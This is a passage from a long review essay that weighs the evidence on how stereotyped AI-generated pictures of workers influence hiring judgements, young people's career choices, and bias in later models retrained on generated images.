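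Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become significantly more biased. The researchers then swapped the labels, telling some participants that the program's answers came from a person and others that people's answers came from an AI. Bias grew in both groups, but less than when participants saw the program's answers correctly labelled. Both the strength of the bias in the answers and the belief that they came from an AI therefore seem to have contributed to the increase.

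In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. One algorithm overestimated this by 25 percentage points on average. After working with it, people's own estimates were about 2 points higher than at the start. In a follow-up, 50 people used only this algorithm, for longer, and their bias reached about 5 points. An accurate algorithm improved people's estimates, and its effect relative to where they started was as large as the biased one's. Yet participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so they seem to have underestimated how much they had learned from the biased one.

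These experiments are good evidence that people can gradually absorb an AI system's bias without noticing. They are weaker evidence about the effects of pictures of workers. Participants saw the program's answer to the same question they had to answer, hundreds of times, and had reason to treat it as expert advice. A picture of a male engineer in a news story doesn't give the reader advice about anyone. The researchers also did not train a second program on the participants' more biased answers, so the experiments don't show whether the bias would keep growing.

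### Age, sex and the ideal recruit

Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment on age, mentioned earlier, tested another part of the prototype. The design resembled that of their first image-search experiment. One group uploaded pictures of occupations, a control group searched for unrelated things, and both estimated the average age of people in each job.

Compared with the control group, people who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed that workers in that occupation were 1.75 years younger, and people who uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years older. The control group already guessed that workers were about 2.15 years younger in occupations they believed women mostly did. Searching for pictures widened this gap by 0.84 years.

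Participants chose which pictures to upload, so the researchers did not control whether someone saw a man or a woman. A person who already imagines dancers as young women may choose a picture of a young woman dancing. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between occupations and between participants, but it could not fully rule out this kind of selection.

The evidence for the reported effect on hiring preferences is weaker. Guilbeault and colleagues asked the control group for the ideal age of a new recruit in each occupation. The more strongly people associated an occupation with men, the older the ideal recruit was, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 54 occupations. The correlation was 0.45 when the researchers instead used the sex of the people in the pictures the other group had uploaded.

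Both correlations use the hiring preferences of people who had not searched for pictures of occupations. They show that people prefer younger recruits for jobs they associate with women, which could harm older women who apply for those jobs, but they cannot show that pictures caused or strengthened this preference. The picture group did rate how willing they were to hire the person in the picture they uploaded, but the control group had no such person to rate, so the two groups' ratings cannot be compared.

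### Stereotypes in text

AI systems also describe people in words, which can give an evaluator a stereotype more directly than a picture can. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on this with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of young white men and women and picked traits that fitted their first impression of each. When given no advice, they tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female traits for women.

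Participants then judged new faces with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. In the first two experiments, the recommendations were single words chosen by the researchers. In the other two, they were descriptions of about 30 words that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote from traits the researchers supplied. Recommendations that matched the stereotype made participants' choices more stereotyped than before. Recommendations that contradicted it reversed the pattern, and participants gave women more of the stereotypically male traits than men.

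To compare the two effects, the researchers divided the bias in participants' choices by the bias in the recommendations. In the second experiment, the result was 0.46 for stereotyped recommendations and 0.29 for reversed ones, which Allan and colleagues interpret as a sign that stereotyped advice spreads more easily. But this measure includes the bias participants started with, which adds to the effect of stereotyped advice and offsets the effect of reversed advice. The scores would therefore differ even if participants had responded equally to both. How often participants followed the advice is better evidence. They accepted stereotyped and reversed suggestions about women equally often, but resisted suggestions that gave men stereotypically female traits.

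Neutral descriptions removed the bias in the third experiment, where GPT-3.5 had to use the supplied traits word for word, but not in the fourth, where it could write more freely.

These results concern text, and the advice stayed on the screen while people made their choices. They show that people follow stereotyped suggestions about a particular person, but do not show that their view of men and women changed afterwards. Participants also chose traits rather than judging anyone's suitability for a job. The experiments are still relevant to employers who ask a chatbot to summarise applicants, because a summary can describe the candidate in stereotyped terms, whereas a stock picture of an engineer does not describe the particular woman who has applied.

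Software can also apply a stereotype without a human evaluator. Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write nearly 40,000 résumés and then score them. It made applicants with women's names an average of 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, with about 11 months less relevant experience. It scored older men highest, though it scored young women above young men.

### Would the effects carry over to real hiring?

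Participants in the financial-manager experiment judged who was *likely* to have the job, whereas an employer wants to know who would do it *well*. Someone might choose the white man in every round because they think white men are the largest group among financial managers, and still hire the Black woman with the better record. The result therefore belongs more with the evidence on beliefs about the workforce than with the evidence on hiring. Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiments come closer to hiring because participants chose between applicants, though only from photographs.

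The effects in those experiments were probably larger because the jobs were unfamiliar. Most people have never seen a peruker, so pictures may be nearly all they can base a judgement on, but a recruiter for an engineering firm has probably met hundreds of engineers. The 7-point difference for financial managers, a familiar job, is therefore a better guide to the effect on recruiters than the 25-point difference for perukers and lapidaries, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

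Participants also did not have to work with the person they chose, explain the choice to a manager or defend it under discrimination law. Some real recruiters may take more care because they do. Others are tired and have a minute for each application, which could make them rely on a prototype more than participants did.

The biggest difference between experiments that force a choice between photographs and real hiring is that real applications contain other information. When two candidates are identical apart from a photograph, even a tiny preference can decide who is chosen. Suppose instead that an employer scores applicants out of 100, that men's and women's scores would otherwise have the same average and a standard deviation of 10, and that seeing stereotyped pictures leads the employer to take 2 points off every woman's score. A woman competing against one man would then win about 44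 percent of the time instead of 50. If the two applications were equally good, the same 2 points would make her lose every time. Forced-choice experiments can therefore detect a preference, but they exaggerate how often it would change who gets the job.

In 2015, Amanda Koch, Susan D'Mello and Paul Sackett pooled 136 results from experiments on simulated employment decisions. On average, participants preferred men for jobs that men mostly hold, and had no strong preference for either sex in other jobs. Experienced professionals showed less bias than students and other working adults. Extra information about the candidates did not consistently reduce the preference for men, but clear evidence of high competence did. Pictures might therefore matter most for candidates whose records are ambiguous, such as people applying for their first job.

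Employers' existing gender preferences also differ between labour markets. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research in which women received fewer callbacks than men with equivalent résumés. Guilbeault and colleagues cite two studies that found the opposite. In one, a set of national experiments, American academics preferred women to men by two to one for posts in science and engineering. Where employers already prefer to hire women, stereotyped pictures might weaken that preference without producing discrimination against women overall.

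Despite these limitations, the experiments make it plausible that pictures affect hiring. Vlasceanu and Amodio twice found a difference in which applicant participants chose, and Glickman and Sharot found that pictures from a widely used generator changed judgements about a familiar job. But none of these studies measured a real hiring decision, and their percentages can't reliably be converted into numbers of jobs lost.

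### What a field test would need

A convincing test would change the pictures that recruiters see and record whom they invite to interview. A large employer or a recruitment website could randomly assign its recruiters to different versions of the same software or training material. One group would see pictures from an unmodified generator, another would see pictures that match the workforce, and a third would see no pictures of people. Applicants should not see the pictures. If the pictures affected who applied, the researchers could not tell whether a change in hiring came from the recruiters or the applicants.

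The applications also have to be comparable, so researchers could send fictitious résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, as many studies of discrimination do. Removing names from real résumés would not work as well, because employers may infer an applicant's sex from the writing. The jobs should be familiar and include some held mostly by women, so that the test could detect harm to male applicants. Recruiters should make some decisions days after they last saw the pictures, to show whether the effect lasts.

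Such a test would have to be very large. Suppose that employers invite 20 percent of applicants to interview, and that stereotyped pictures lower the rate for women to 18 percent but do not change it for men. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change in the gap between men and women, researchers comparing two sets of pictures would need about 12,000 applications from each sex for each set, or roughly 49,000 in total. They would need still more if each recruiter handled many applications, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. Detecting a fall of 5 points would take only about 7,600 applications in total. A small field test that found no effect could therefore rule out a large change in hiring, but not one of 2 points.

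## How pictures affect viewers' own career choices

Employers can only choose among the people who apply, so pictures that discourage girls from pursuing engineering could affect who becomes an engineer even if they had no effect on hiring decisions.

### Three routes from a picture to an ambition

Viewers may use pictures to work out what kind of person belongs in a job. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson argued in 1981 that people discard occupations whose image clashes with how they see themselves. A boy who sees only female nurses might rule out nursing without thinking he would be bad at it. Pictures that affect viewers this way would mainly reduce their interest in a job. They would worsen performance only if viewers also concluded that people like them lack the ability, and stopped trying.

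Viewers may also expect others to treat them as outsiders. A woman can be sure she would make a good programmer and still dislike the idea of being the only woman in the office. Psychologists call the feeling of fitting in "belonging" and the details of a setting that strengthen or weaken it "belonging cues". People who expect not to belong in a field are more likely to avoid it. According to the theory of stereotype threat, people also do worse on a difficult test when they fear confirming a bad stereotype of their group.

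A lack of role models could also affect career choices. *Effects of Videos With AI-Generated Images* (Romanik and Wegner, 2025) describes a school programme based on social cognitive career theory. According to this theory, people become interested in work they think they can do and expect to benefit from. Seeing someone similar to themselves succeed can raise both expectations. Without such an example, they should be less interested, and they may also perform worse because people who expect to fail put in less effort. But the effect of AI-generated images depends on what else viewers see. For instance, a girl whose aunt is a surgeon already has a role model.

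### Search results and belonging

Danaë Metaxa and colleagues ran the experiment closest to one on AI-generated pictures. In *An Image of Society* (2021), they first compared image search results for common occupations with the US workforce. For an occupation in which half the workers are women, women made up 42 percent of the people in the results. For one in which 22 percent of workers are people of color, people of color made up 16 percent. Women's representation had barely improved since a 2015 study by Kay, Matuszek and Munson.

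The researchers then showed people search results with different proportions of women and people of color, and asked what they thought of the occupation and whether they would belong in it. Both proportions affected the answers, as did participants' own gender and race. Metaxa said in Stanford HAI's *Danaë Metaxa* (2021) that women and people of color were more likely to feel alienated when the results underrepresented people like them.

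This is the best direct evidence that pictures of workers affect viewers' sense of their own place in a field. However, it is limited to what people said about pictures they had just seen, and they did not have to choose a course or apply for a job. Generated pictures are often much more skewed than these search results. The gap for women was 8 percentage points in the search results and 38 points in SDXL's pictures of scientists. Generated pictures might therefore have a larger effect, but the experiment did not test them.

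In an earlier experiment, in 2007, Mary Murphy, Claude Steele and James Gross showed mathematics, science and engineering students a video advertising a conference. Women who saw a version with three men for every woman expected to belong less, and were less interested in attending, than women who saw a version with equal numbers. The sample was only a few dozen students.

Some evidence also comes from real behaviour. In 2019, René Kizilcec and Andrew Saltarelli added a photograph and a statement welcoming women to an online advertisement for a science and technology course. Women clicked on it 26 percent more often than on the standard version, while men's clicks did not change. Similar additions to the enrolment page raised women's share of enrolments by up to 18 percent in relative terms. Since the photograph always came with a statement, the experiments can't show how much the picture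 contributed. Clicking on an advertisement is also a much smaller commitment than choosing a career.

### Surroundings can put women off too

Pictures of workers also show rooms, clothes and equipment. In 2009, Sapna Cheryan and colleagues tested whether such details affect students' interest in a field by changing the objects in a computer science classroom. Some students saw a room with a *Star Trek* poster and video games, and others saw the same room with a nature poster and phone books. Women were less interested in computer science than men were when the room had the *Star Trek* poster and video games, but equally interested when it had the other objects.

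Three further experiments suggested that a sense of belonging explained the effect. The stereotypical objects made the setting seem masculine, and women felt they would fit in less, even when the researchers described an all-female group. Men did not react the same way. The classroom experiment was small, and people in a laboratory may pay more attention to posters than students on their way to a lecture would.

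If the result holds for pictures, showing more women in a job will not always make it appeal to girls. An audit would count a picture of a woman programmer alone in a dark room full of screens and action figures as counter-stereotypic, but many girls might still find the job unappealing. Metaxa found a similar effect with web pages. In an experiment described by Stanford HAI, the look of a computer science course page affected whether women felt they belonged in the course, thought they could succeed and wanted to take it.

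Wording can have a similar effect. In 2011, Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay gave people job advertisements containing more masculine words, such as "leader" and "competitive", or more feminine ones. Masculine wording led readers to think more men worked in the occupation and made the jobs less appealing to women. Women's expectations about whether they would belong helped explain the lower appeal, but their views of their own skills did not. This supports the idea that people avoid jobs where they expect to be outsiders, even when they think they could do the work.

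### What children believe at six

Children form some of these beliefs very early. In a 2017 study, Lin Bian, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Andrei Cimpian found that girls began at about age six to see boys as more likely than girls to be "really, really smart", and then to avoid games meant for such children (summarised in Science in School, 2026). In one task, children heard about a very clever person and guessed who it was from pictures of unfamiliar men and women. At five, girls and boys each chose their own sex about 70 percent of the time. At six, boys still did so about two-thirds of the time, but girls did so only about half the time.

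The researchers also offered six- and seven-year-olds two new games, one for children who were "really, really smart" and one for children who tried hard. Girls were less interested than boys in the first game but about equally interested in the second. This connects a belief about ability to a small choice. The study did not examine where the belief came from, so it can't show that pictures of male scientists caused it. Most of the children were white, middle-class Americans.

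Six-year-olds don't think boys are better at everything technical. The American Institutes for Research's *Gender Stereotypes About STEM Abilities* (2024), a summary of a meta-analysis, gives these figures. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

| Subject | Six-year-olds who say boys are better | Who say girls are better | Who see no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 52% | 10% | 39% |
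| Computing | 35% | 22% | 43% |
| Mathematics | 28% | 32% | 41% |

The pattern is consistent with children learning from pictures of engineers and programmers, most of whom are men, but also with their learning from the engineers and programmers they know or from what their parents say. *Divergence in children's gender stereotypes and motivation across STEM fields* (Master, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split between fields among 2,765 American pupils in grades 1 to 12, so results for engineering may not apply to science in general.

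A 2021 experiment by Allison Master, Andrew Meltzoff and Sapna Cheryan comes closer to showing cause and effect. They told eight- and nine-year-old girls that girls were less interested than boys in one activity, and that girls and boys were equally interested in another. Only about a third of the girls then chose the activity described as less interesting to girls. A belief about who likes something can therefore change what a girl picks, at least for a few minutes. But the researchers stated the stereotype outright, whereas a child looking at pictures has to infer it.

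### Stereotype threat and test scores

The evidence that stereotype threat affects performance has become much weaker since the 1990s, but papers on image generators often cite it as a settled reason why stereotyped pictures hold people back.

Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced the term "stereotype threat" in 1995 for the risk of confirming, as true of oneself, a negative stereotype about one's group. In their best-known experiment, Black and white students answered difficult verbal questions from a graduate admissions test. Black students did worse when the researchers described the test as a measure of verbal ability than when they described it as a problem-solving task. The researchers adjusted the results for students' earlier test scores. Many later accounts left out this adjustment and wrongly suggested that removing the threat had closed the whole gap between Black and white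 students.

Other researchers soon reported the same effect for women and mathematics. *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* (Inglis and O'Hagan, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of 47 laboratory studies in which women scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on average under stereotype threat. If researchers tended to publish only the studies that found the effect, that average overstates it.

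In 2018, Paulette Flore, Joris Mulder and Jelte Wicherts published a preregistered study of stereotype threat in 2,064 Dutch pupils aged 13 and 14. Stereotype threat had no overall effect on the girls' mathematics scores. It also had no effect on girls who cared more about mathematics, identified more strongly as girls or felt more anxious about the subject. The difficulty of the questions made no difference either.

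Earlier researchers had argued that asking students for their gender before a test, instead of afterwards, lowered girls' scores. Inglis and O'Hagan examined this claim in a preregistered study of a British mathematics competition for schools and found no evidence for it.

*Registered Replication Report* (Stoevenbelt and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of a single classic experiment. It repeated a 2005 experiment with only 45 women, which had found that women did much worse on a mathematics test when the researchers presented it as a measure of gender differences (d = −0.82). The eight repetitions included 1,502 people in total. Among the 822 women, the effect was −0.006 (95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.14). That interval excludes even the modest average effect in the earlier laboratory studies.

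The results of older studies also depend on how closely the experiment resembled a real test. A University of Minnesota team pooled 212 laboratory experiments and separated the more realistic ones from the rest, as the Fordham Institute explains. The team concluded that the effect of stereotype threat ranged from negligible to small, according to *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat* (Dolan, 2019).

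Mary Murphy, who ran the experiment with the conference video, disagrees that the theory has failed. In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, she argues that almost everyone sometimes worries about being judged by a stereotype, but that this worry lowers scores only when the test is very hard and the result matters to the person. She also thinks stereotypes about women's mathematical ability have weakened since the 1990s, so the old experiments may no longer work.

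The first defence is hard to test fully, because researchers can't reasonably set out to frighten students during an exam that decides their future. But the Dutch study looked at difficulty and at how much the girls cared about mathematics, and neither made a difference. The second defence may be correct, but it would not help critics of image generators much. If the effect has faded because the culture has changed, experiments from the 1990s are a poor guide to how pictures affect girls now.

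The evidence for Black students is less complete. Murphy cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which effects related to race seem to persist. But Alston, Darity and colleagues ran experiments at a historically Black university and found no effect on performance, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a white man. In *Stereotype Threat in Black College Students Across Many Operationalizations*, Forscher, Taylor and colleagues (2019) describe a large project across many laboratories that should provide a much better answer.

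None of these experiments tested pictures of workers. They mostly changed what people heard about a test just before taking it. The failed replications therefore do not weaken the evidence on belonging and interest, since someone can do well in a subject and still not want to work among people who seem unlike them.

### Role models and real choices

Field experiments on role models are more encouraging, and they measured exam results and courses taken instead of stated feelings. According to the World Bank, about 1,600 secondary school students in Uganda went to a cinema screening between a week and a month before their national exams. Half saw *Queen of Katwe*, a film based on the life of Phiona Mutesi, a girl from a Kampala slum who became an international chess player. The others saw a different film.

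*Role models in movies* (Riley, 2021) reports that 85 percent of the younger students who saw *Queen of Katwe* passed mathematics, compared with 73 percent of those who did not. Quartz covered an early version of the results, in which final-year students' scores improved by 0.13 standard deviations and they became 6 percentage points more likely to get a place at a public university. In the later published version, *Role Models in Movies* (Riley, 2024), the benefits were largest for girls, who were also more likely to stay in education in the following years.

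Every student saw a film, so the outing itself can't explain the difference. But the two films differed in many ways besides the sex of the main character. *Queen of Katwe* is set in Uganda and its message is that hard work pays off, so students may have responded to the setting and message as much as to seeing a girl succeed.

Catherine Porter and Danila Serra (2020) invited two women who had studied economics at an American university to speak to some of its introductory classes. The speakers were successful and charismatic, and current students had helped choose them. The visits raised the share of women who went on to major in economics by 8 percentage points, from 9 percent, and had no significant effect on men. The study covered one university and two carefully chosen speakers, so similar visits might have less effect elsewhere.

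In a much larger French trial, Thomas Breda and colleagues (2023) sent 56 women who worked in science to speak to high school classes for an hour. The experiment included nearly 20,000 students. Among girls in the final year of the science track, the share who entered selective science programmes rose by about 3 percentage points, and the increase came mainly from high achievers. Younger students did not noticeably change their choice of track.

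The table puts the three results side by side. The last column converts each difference between percentages into a rough Cohen's d.

| Trial | Outcome | Without role model | With role model | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley | Younger students who passed mathematics | 73% | 85% | 0.4 |
| Porter and Serra | Women who majored in economics | 9% | 17% | 0.4 |
| Breda and colleagues | Final-year girls who entered selective science programmes | 11% | 14% | 0.15 |

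The French figure is probably the best guide to what a widely used programme would achieve, since it averages over many speakers and schools. An effect of a few points is still large for one hour. All three trials gave students an inspiring example, and none tested discouraging ones. They support the claim that good examples help, but they don't show that a stereotyped picture does a similar amount of harm.

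### Showing students generated pictures of workers

Romanik and Wegner tested whether generated pictures could provide such examples. They made three videos, each about two minutes long, that showed pictures of STEM workers of varied sex, ethnicity and appearance while a voice explained the work. They studied children aged 7 to 12 in a German university's programme for pupils gifted in science. Children in five courses saw the videos during two programming workshops, and 64 of them completed both surveys. Children in five other courses, 73 in all, did the same workshops without the videos.

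The videos had no significant effect on interest in STEM, confidence about working in it, expected rewards or career plans. The average desire for a STEM career, on a six-point scale, went from 3.88 to 3.80 in the video group and from 4.00 to 3.96 in the other group. Interest in STEM fell in both groups, probably because the programming tasks were too hard for many of the children to finish.

The children's idea of who works in STEM hardly changed either. On a scale from −3 to 3, where negative numbers mean men are in the majority, the average went from −0.42 to −0.48 in the group that saw the videos and from −0.45 to −0.29 in the group that did not. Yet 45 of the 64 children who saw the videos said they had learned something new about people in STEM jobs, compared with 34 of the 73 who did not see them.

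Romanik and Wegner suggest that the children were already very keen on science, which left little room for improvement, and may not have identified with workers so much older than themselves. The group that saw the videos included only 19 girls, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

*Leveraging AI-Generated Visuals for Enhancing Management of Career Orientation* (ul Islam, Ul Nisa and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result. The researchers assigned 150 Indian commerce students aged 17 and 18 to leadership workshops with or without videos of varied AI-generated managers. The videos did not significantly change the students' confidence, interest or career plans. The study's design, measure labels and reliability figures are nearly identical to those of the German study, so it would be unwise to count it as independent confirmation.

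Both studies compared videos with no videos, and neither included a group that saw stereotyped pictures, so they can't show whether the people pictured made any difference. No published experiment appears to have shown children or students stereotyped AI-generated pictures of workers and then measured their career plans. The claim that such pictures narrow young people's ambitions still rests on evidence about search results, classrooms and other settings.

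### Why a person with a story may work better

Role models give students information that a picture can't. The speakers in Porter and Serra's study had taken the same introductory course as their audience and could describe what happened afterwards, including the jobs the course led to. A student who doubts that economics is for her learns from such a speaker that someone like her chose it and did well. A generated picture of a woman economist isn't evidence of that, because it doesn't show a real person.

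A role model's effect seems to depend on the details of her story. The World Bank describes an earlier experiment in which a successful role model from a poor background helped, while a successful one who had grown up well off had no effect. A picture of a woman in a suit doesn't show what background she came from. Breda and colleagues also found that their most effective speakers improved students' view of scientific careers without dwelling on how few women have them.

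The time and attention viewers give a picture probably matter too. *Queen of Katwe* follows one girl through failure and success for two hours, while a reader may glance at a stock picture for a second. No experiment has separated these explanations by showing students the same face with and without a name and a history. The clicks on Kizilcec and Saltarelli's advertisement suggest that an anonymous photograph may influence a small decision, at least when it appears with a welcoming statement.

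A publisher could give the engineer in an AI-generated image a name and an invented life story. It is not known whether this would encourage anyone to become an engineer, and a girl who later found out that the engineer was fictional might feel cheated. A photograph of a real engineer, with two sentences on how she became one, would avoid that problem and cost little more.

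## How stereotyped pictures are chosen, repeated and fed back into AI systems

Audits count the pictures a model generates, but the public sees only the ones people publish. Someone who needs a picture of an engineer for a slide typically gets several from the generator and keeps one. If that picture ends up on a textbook cover, thousands of pupils may see it without knowing that AI made it. A company may later collect it from the web to train another model. These steps can increase or reduce the skew in the original output.

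### Picking one picture from several

Suppose a user asks for four pictures of a software developer and publishes one. The table gives the chance that the published picture shows a woman, for three generators and three kinds of user. It assumes that the sex of the person in one picture doesn't affect the others.

| Women among the generator's pictures | User picks at random | User picks a man if possible | User picks a woman if possible |
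|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (SDXL) | 2% | almost 0% | 8% |
| 20.3% (matches US workforce) | 20% | 0.2% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 94% |

With SDXL, even a user who wants to show a woman will rarely find one among the four images, and has to ask for one in the prompt. When the generator is balanced, the user's preference almost entirely determines whether the chosen picture shows a man or a woman. A company could therefore balance its model's output perfectly and still see mostly male developers in published pictures, if most users think of developers as men.

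In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) studied both the pictures that AI tools offer and the ones people choose. In 2024, they collected 1,110 pictures from ChatGPT, Midjourney and the design tool Canva, and found that the sets leaned towards sex and racial stereotypes. They then ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults, who were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when more of the options were stereotyped.

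That would happen even if everyone chose at random, so we can learn little about psychology from it. The finding that participants' existing biases also influenced their choices is more informative, because it means they did not simply pass on the mix they received.

Making participants aware of the stereotypes had a limited effect. They could correct their choices when they considered a stereotype harmful, but they still chose stereotypes they considered harmless. Many users may see a picture of a male surgeon or a female nurse as harmless because it insults nobody. If so, a warning beside the generator would be least effective against the pictures that critics of occupational stereotyping worry about. Offering fewer stereotyped pictures looks more promising, since Gao and colleagues found that this reduced both biased choices and biased beliefs.

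Professionals might choose more carefully than participants in an experiment, because they answer to clients and readers. They also seem to want to keep making the choice themselves. Adobe's *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026) reports a survey of more than 16,000 creators, in which 75 percent described creative AI as integrated or essential to their work and 85 percent said they should always make the final creative decision. Adobe sells such tools, so the 75 percent figure may overstate how much creators rely on them.

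### How many published pictures are generated?

The clearest figures come from Adobe Stock, which sells pictures to publishers and advertisers. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that in May 2025, almost half of the library's images were AI-generated, according to the photo producer Robert Kneschke. Contributors had uploaded more than 300 million of them in three years, a total that real photographs had taken 20 years to reach. In October 2025, a user on Adobe's forum put the share at about 48 percent in *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025).

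These figures cover pictures offered for sale. Buyers can filter out generated pictures, and many of the 300 million may never appear anywhere else, so the share of generated pictures in newspapers and textbooks could be much lower.

Researchers have measured AI-generated text better than AI-generated pictures. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated text in August 2026. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Neither figure can be applied to pictures, because a journalist can illustrate a human-written article with a generated picture, or an AI-written one with a photograph.

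It is unknown what share of published AI pictures show people at work. Some studies have analysed AI pictures that users chose to post. For example, *Perpetuating sex gaze in the digital era* (Xie, Tan and Díaz-Soloaga, 2025) covers Weibo, and *Amplification of conventional female gender displays and reinforcement of Asian stereotypes* (2025) covers a public Facebook group. Both concentrate on how the pictures portray women, so they can't provide that share. Without it, nobody can say how many stereotyped pictures of workers a typical person sees in a week, and estimating the effect on the population from laboratory results remains guesswork.

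### Losing track of where a picture came from

Viewers often can't tell that a picture is AI-generated. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people tried to distinguish difficult AI pictures from real photographs and were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Professional buyers can also miss AI-generated material. In the forum thread *Adobe Stock is no longer fit for professional use*, someone editing a video describes downloading ten items and nearly using at least three in the final cut before noticing that they were AI-generated. Another user, who has to disclose AI-generated material to the public, complains of having to guess because sellers mislabel it.

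Labels can also disappear as people share a picture. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes a generated clip of an explosion that first appeared on a YouTube channel devoted to AI explosions. Other people later shared it on TikTok as real footage from Iran. Some platforms are better at labelling material they can recognise. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* summarises a March 2026 check by the online publication Indicator, in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, but large gaps remained elsewhere.

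AlDahoul and colleagues found that telling people a picture was AI-generated did not significantly change its influence, so missing labels may affect viewers' beliefs less than expected. Missing labels matter more for training, because developers have to identify generated pictures to keep them out of a new dataset.

### Repetition and authority

In *How AI Can Distort Human Beliefs*, a 2023 article in *Science*, the psychologist Celeste Kidd and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that biases people pick up from generative AI could become unusually hard to correct. People form beliefs from a small sample of the available information and are most open to influence when they are unsure, which is also when they are likely to consult an AI system. The system answers without the hesitation a doubtful person would show, so they treat it as knowledgeable. Once they feel certain, they stop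 looking for information and give later evidence less weight. Repeated exposure strengthens the belief, and the biased output may enter the training data of later systems, which then expose people to the same bias again.

The argument fits a chatbot's answers better than most pictures, because someone who orders a picture of a nurse for a slide isn't trying to learn who nurses are. But a child who asks a chatbot to show what an engineer looks like may well want to learn who engineers are.

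Evidence since 2023 partly supports the claim about authority. Glickman and Sharot found that people absorbed more of a program's bias when they knew its answers came from an AI, but the AI label had no such effect in AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments with pictures.

The evidence on repetition is weaker. Sim and colleagues showed people 48 pictures of workers in one sitting without increasing their automatic bias. Repetition does make written statements seem truer, but Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber found in 2021 that the largest increase came the second time people saw a statement, and that further repetitions added less and less. If pictures work the same way, people who have already seen hundreds of pictures of male engineers will be affected very little by another one.

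Kidd and Birhane's claim that people pick up biases from AI has held up reasonably well, but nobody has properly tested their claim that these biases then resist correction. Allan and colleagues reversed participants' stereotyped judgements with suggestions that contradicted the stereotype, so such judgements seem easy to change, but these were first impressions of strangers, not settled convictions. No experiment on pictures of workers appears to have followed viewers for longer than the three days in Guilbeault and colleagues' study.

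### Training a model on its own pictures

Retraining on generated pictures can increase a skew, because the new model exaggerates a skew that the previous model had already exaggerated. Suppose women are 40 percent of the scientists in a collection of photographs, and each model draws women one-fifth less often than they appear in its training data. The first model draws 32 percent women. Its developers then train a second model on equal parts original photographs and generated pictures. Women are 36 percent of the scientists in that mixture, so the second model draws 28.8 percent women.

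In general:

women's share of the next model's pictures = 0.8 × [(1 − g) × 40% + g × previous model's share]

Here g is the fraction of the training pictures that an earlier model generated.

| Generated fraction (g) | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | After many more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% | 30% |
| 50% | 32% | 28.8% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 26.7% |
| 100% | 32% | 25.6% | 20.5% | 16.4% | 0% |

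Women disappear from the generated pictures only if the original photographs are all removed from the training data. If half of the photographs stay in the mixture, women's share falls from 40 percent and levels off at 26.7 percent. The first model's exaggeration accounts for 8 of the 13.3 points lost. The loop also depends on which pictures people publish, so if users prefer pictures of women scientists, developers will collect pictures that are less skewed than the ones the model generated.

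The one-fifth figure is invented, and a real model exaggerates more for some jobs than for others. Gupta and Brown found that images differed most from the actual workforce in jobs with nearly equal numbers of women and men, so retraining may have the most exaggeration to amplify in those jobs.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a more general limit for software that labels data, such as a program that tags photographs. In each round, people label m new examples and the model labels k. If the model never adds more than δ to the bias in its training data, then however many rounds follow:

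total added bias ≤ δ × (m + k) ÷ m

The bias can reach at most twice δ if people and the model label equal numbers of examples, and at most ten times δ if the model labels nine examples for every one that people label.

The size of δ depends on how the model handles uncertainty. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a dataset of women in healthcare, where two-thirds are nurses, one-third are doctors, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes them. A program that always gives the most likely answer labels every woman a nurse. If it instead answers "nurse" two-thirds of the time, it makes more mistakes about individuals but preserves the proportions, so retraining on its labels doesn't increase the bias. In their experiments, gender bias grew considerably when software labelled who was doing what in a photograph, but stayed stable in a simpler image-sorting task.

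### What retraining experiments found

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, mostly did not find the increase in bias they expected. They replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 and then 100 percent of about 2.8 million captioned web pictures with pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the same captions. They then trained a model that matches pictures to text. As the generated share rose, the gap in how well the model found pictures of men and women narrowed on one test. The gap between age groups widened, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of the results showed no clear trend.

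They also trained two programs to write captions. Gender bias showed no trend in either, but a measure of skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in one of them.

One likely reason is that the original photographs were already skewed. In one of the collections, annotators marked 7,466 pictures as showing men and 3,314 as showing women, so replacing them with skewed generated pictures changed little. Another is that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, which may have kept the models from learning what men and women look like. Better generators have removed much of that accidental protection. The experiment also involved only one round of replacement and tested models that recognise or describe pictures, not ones that make them.

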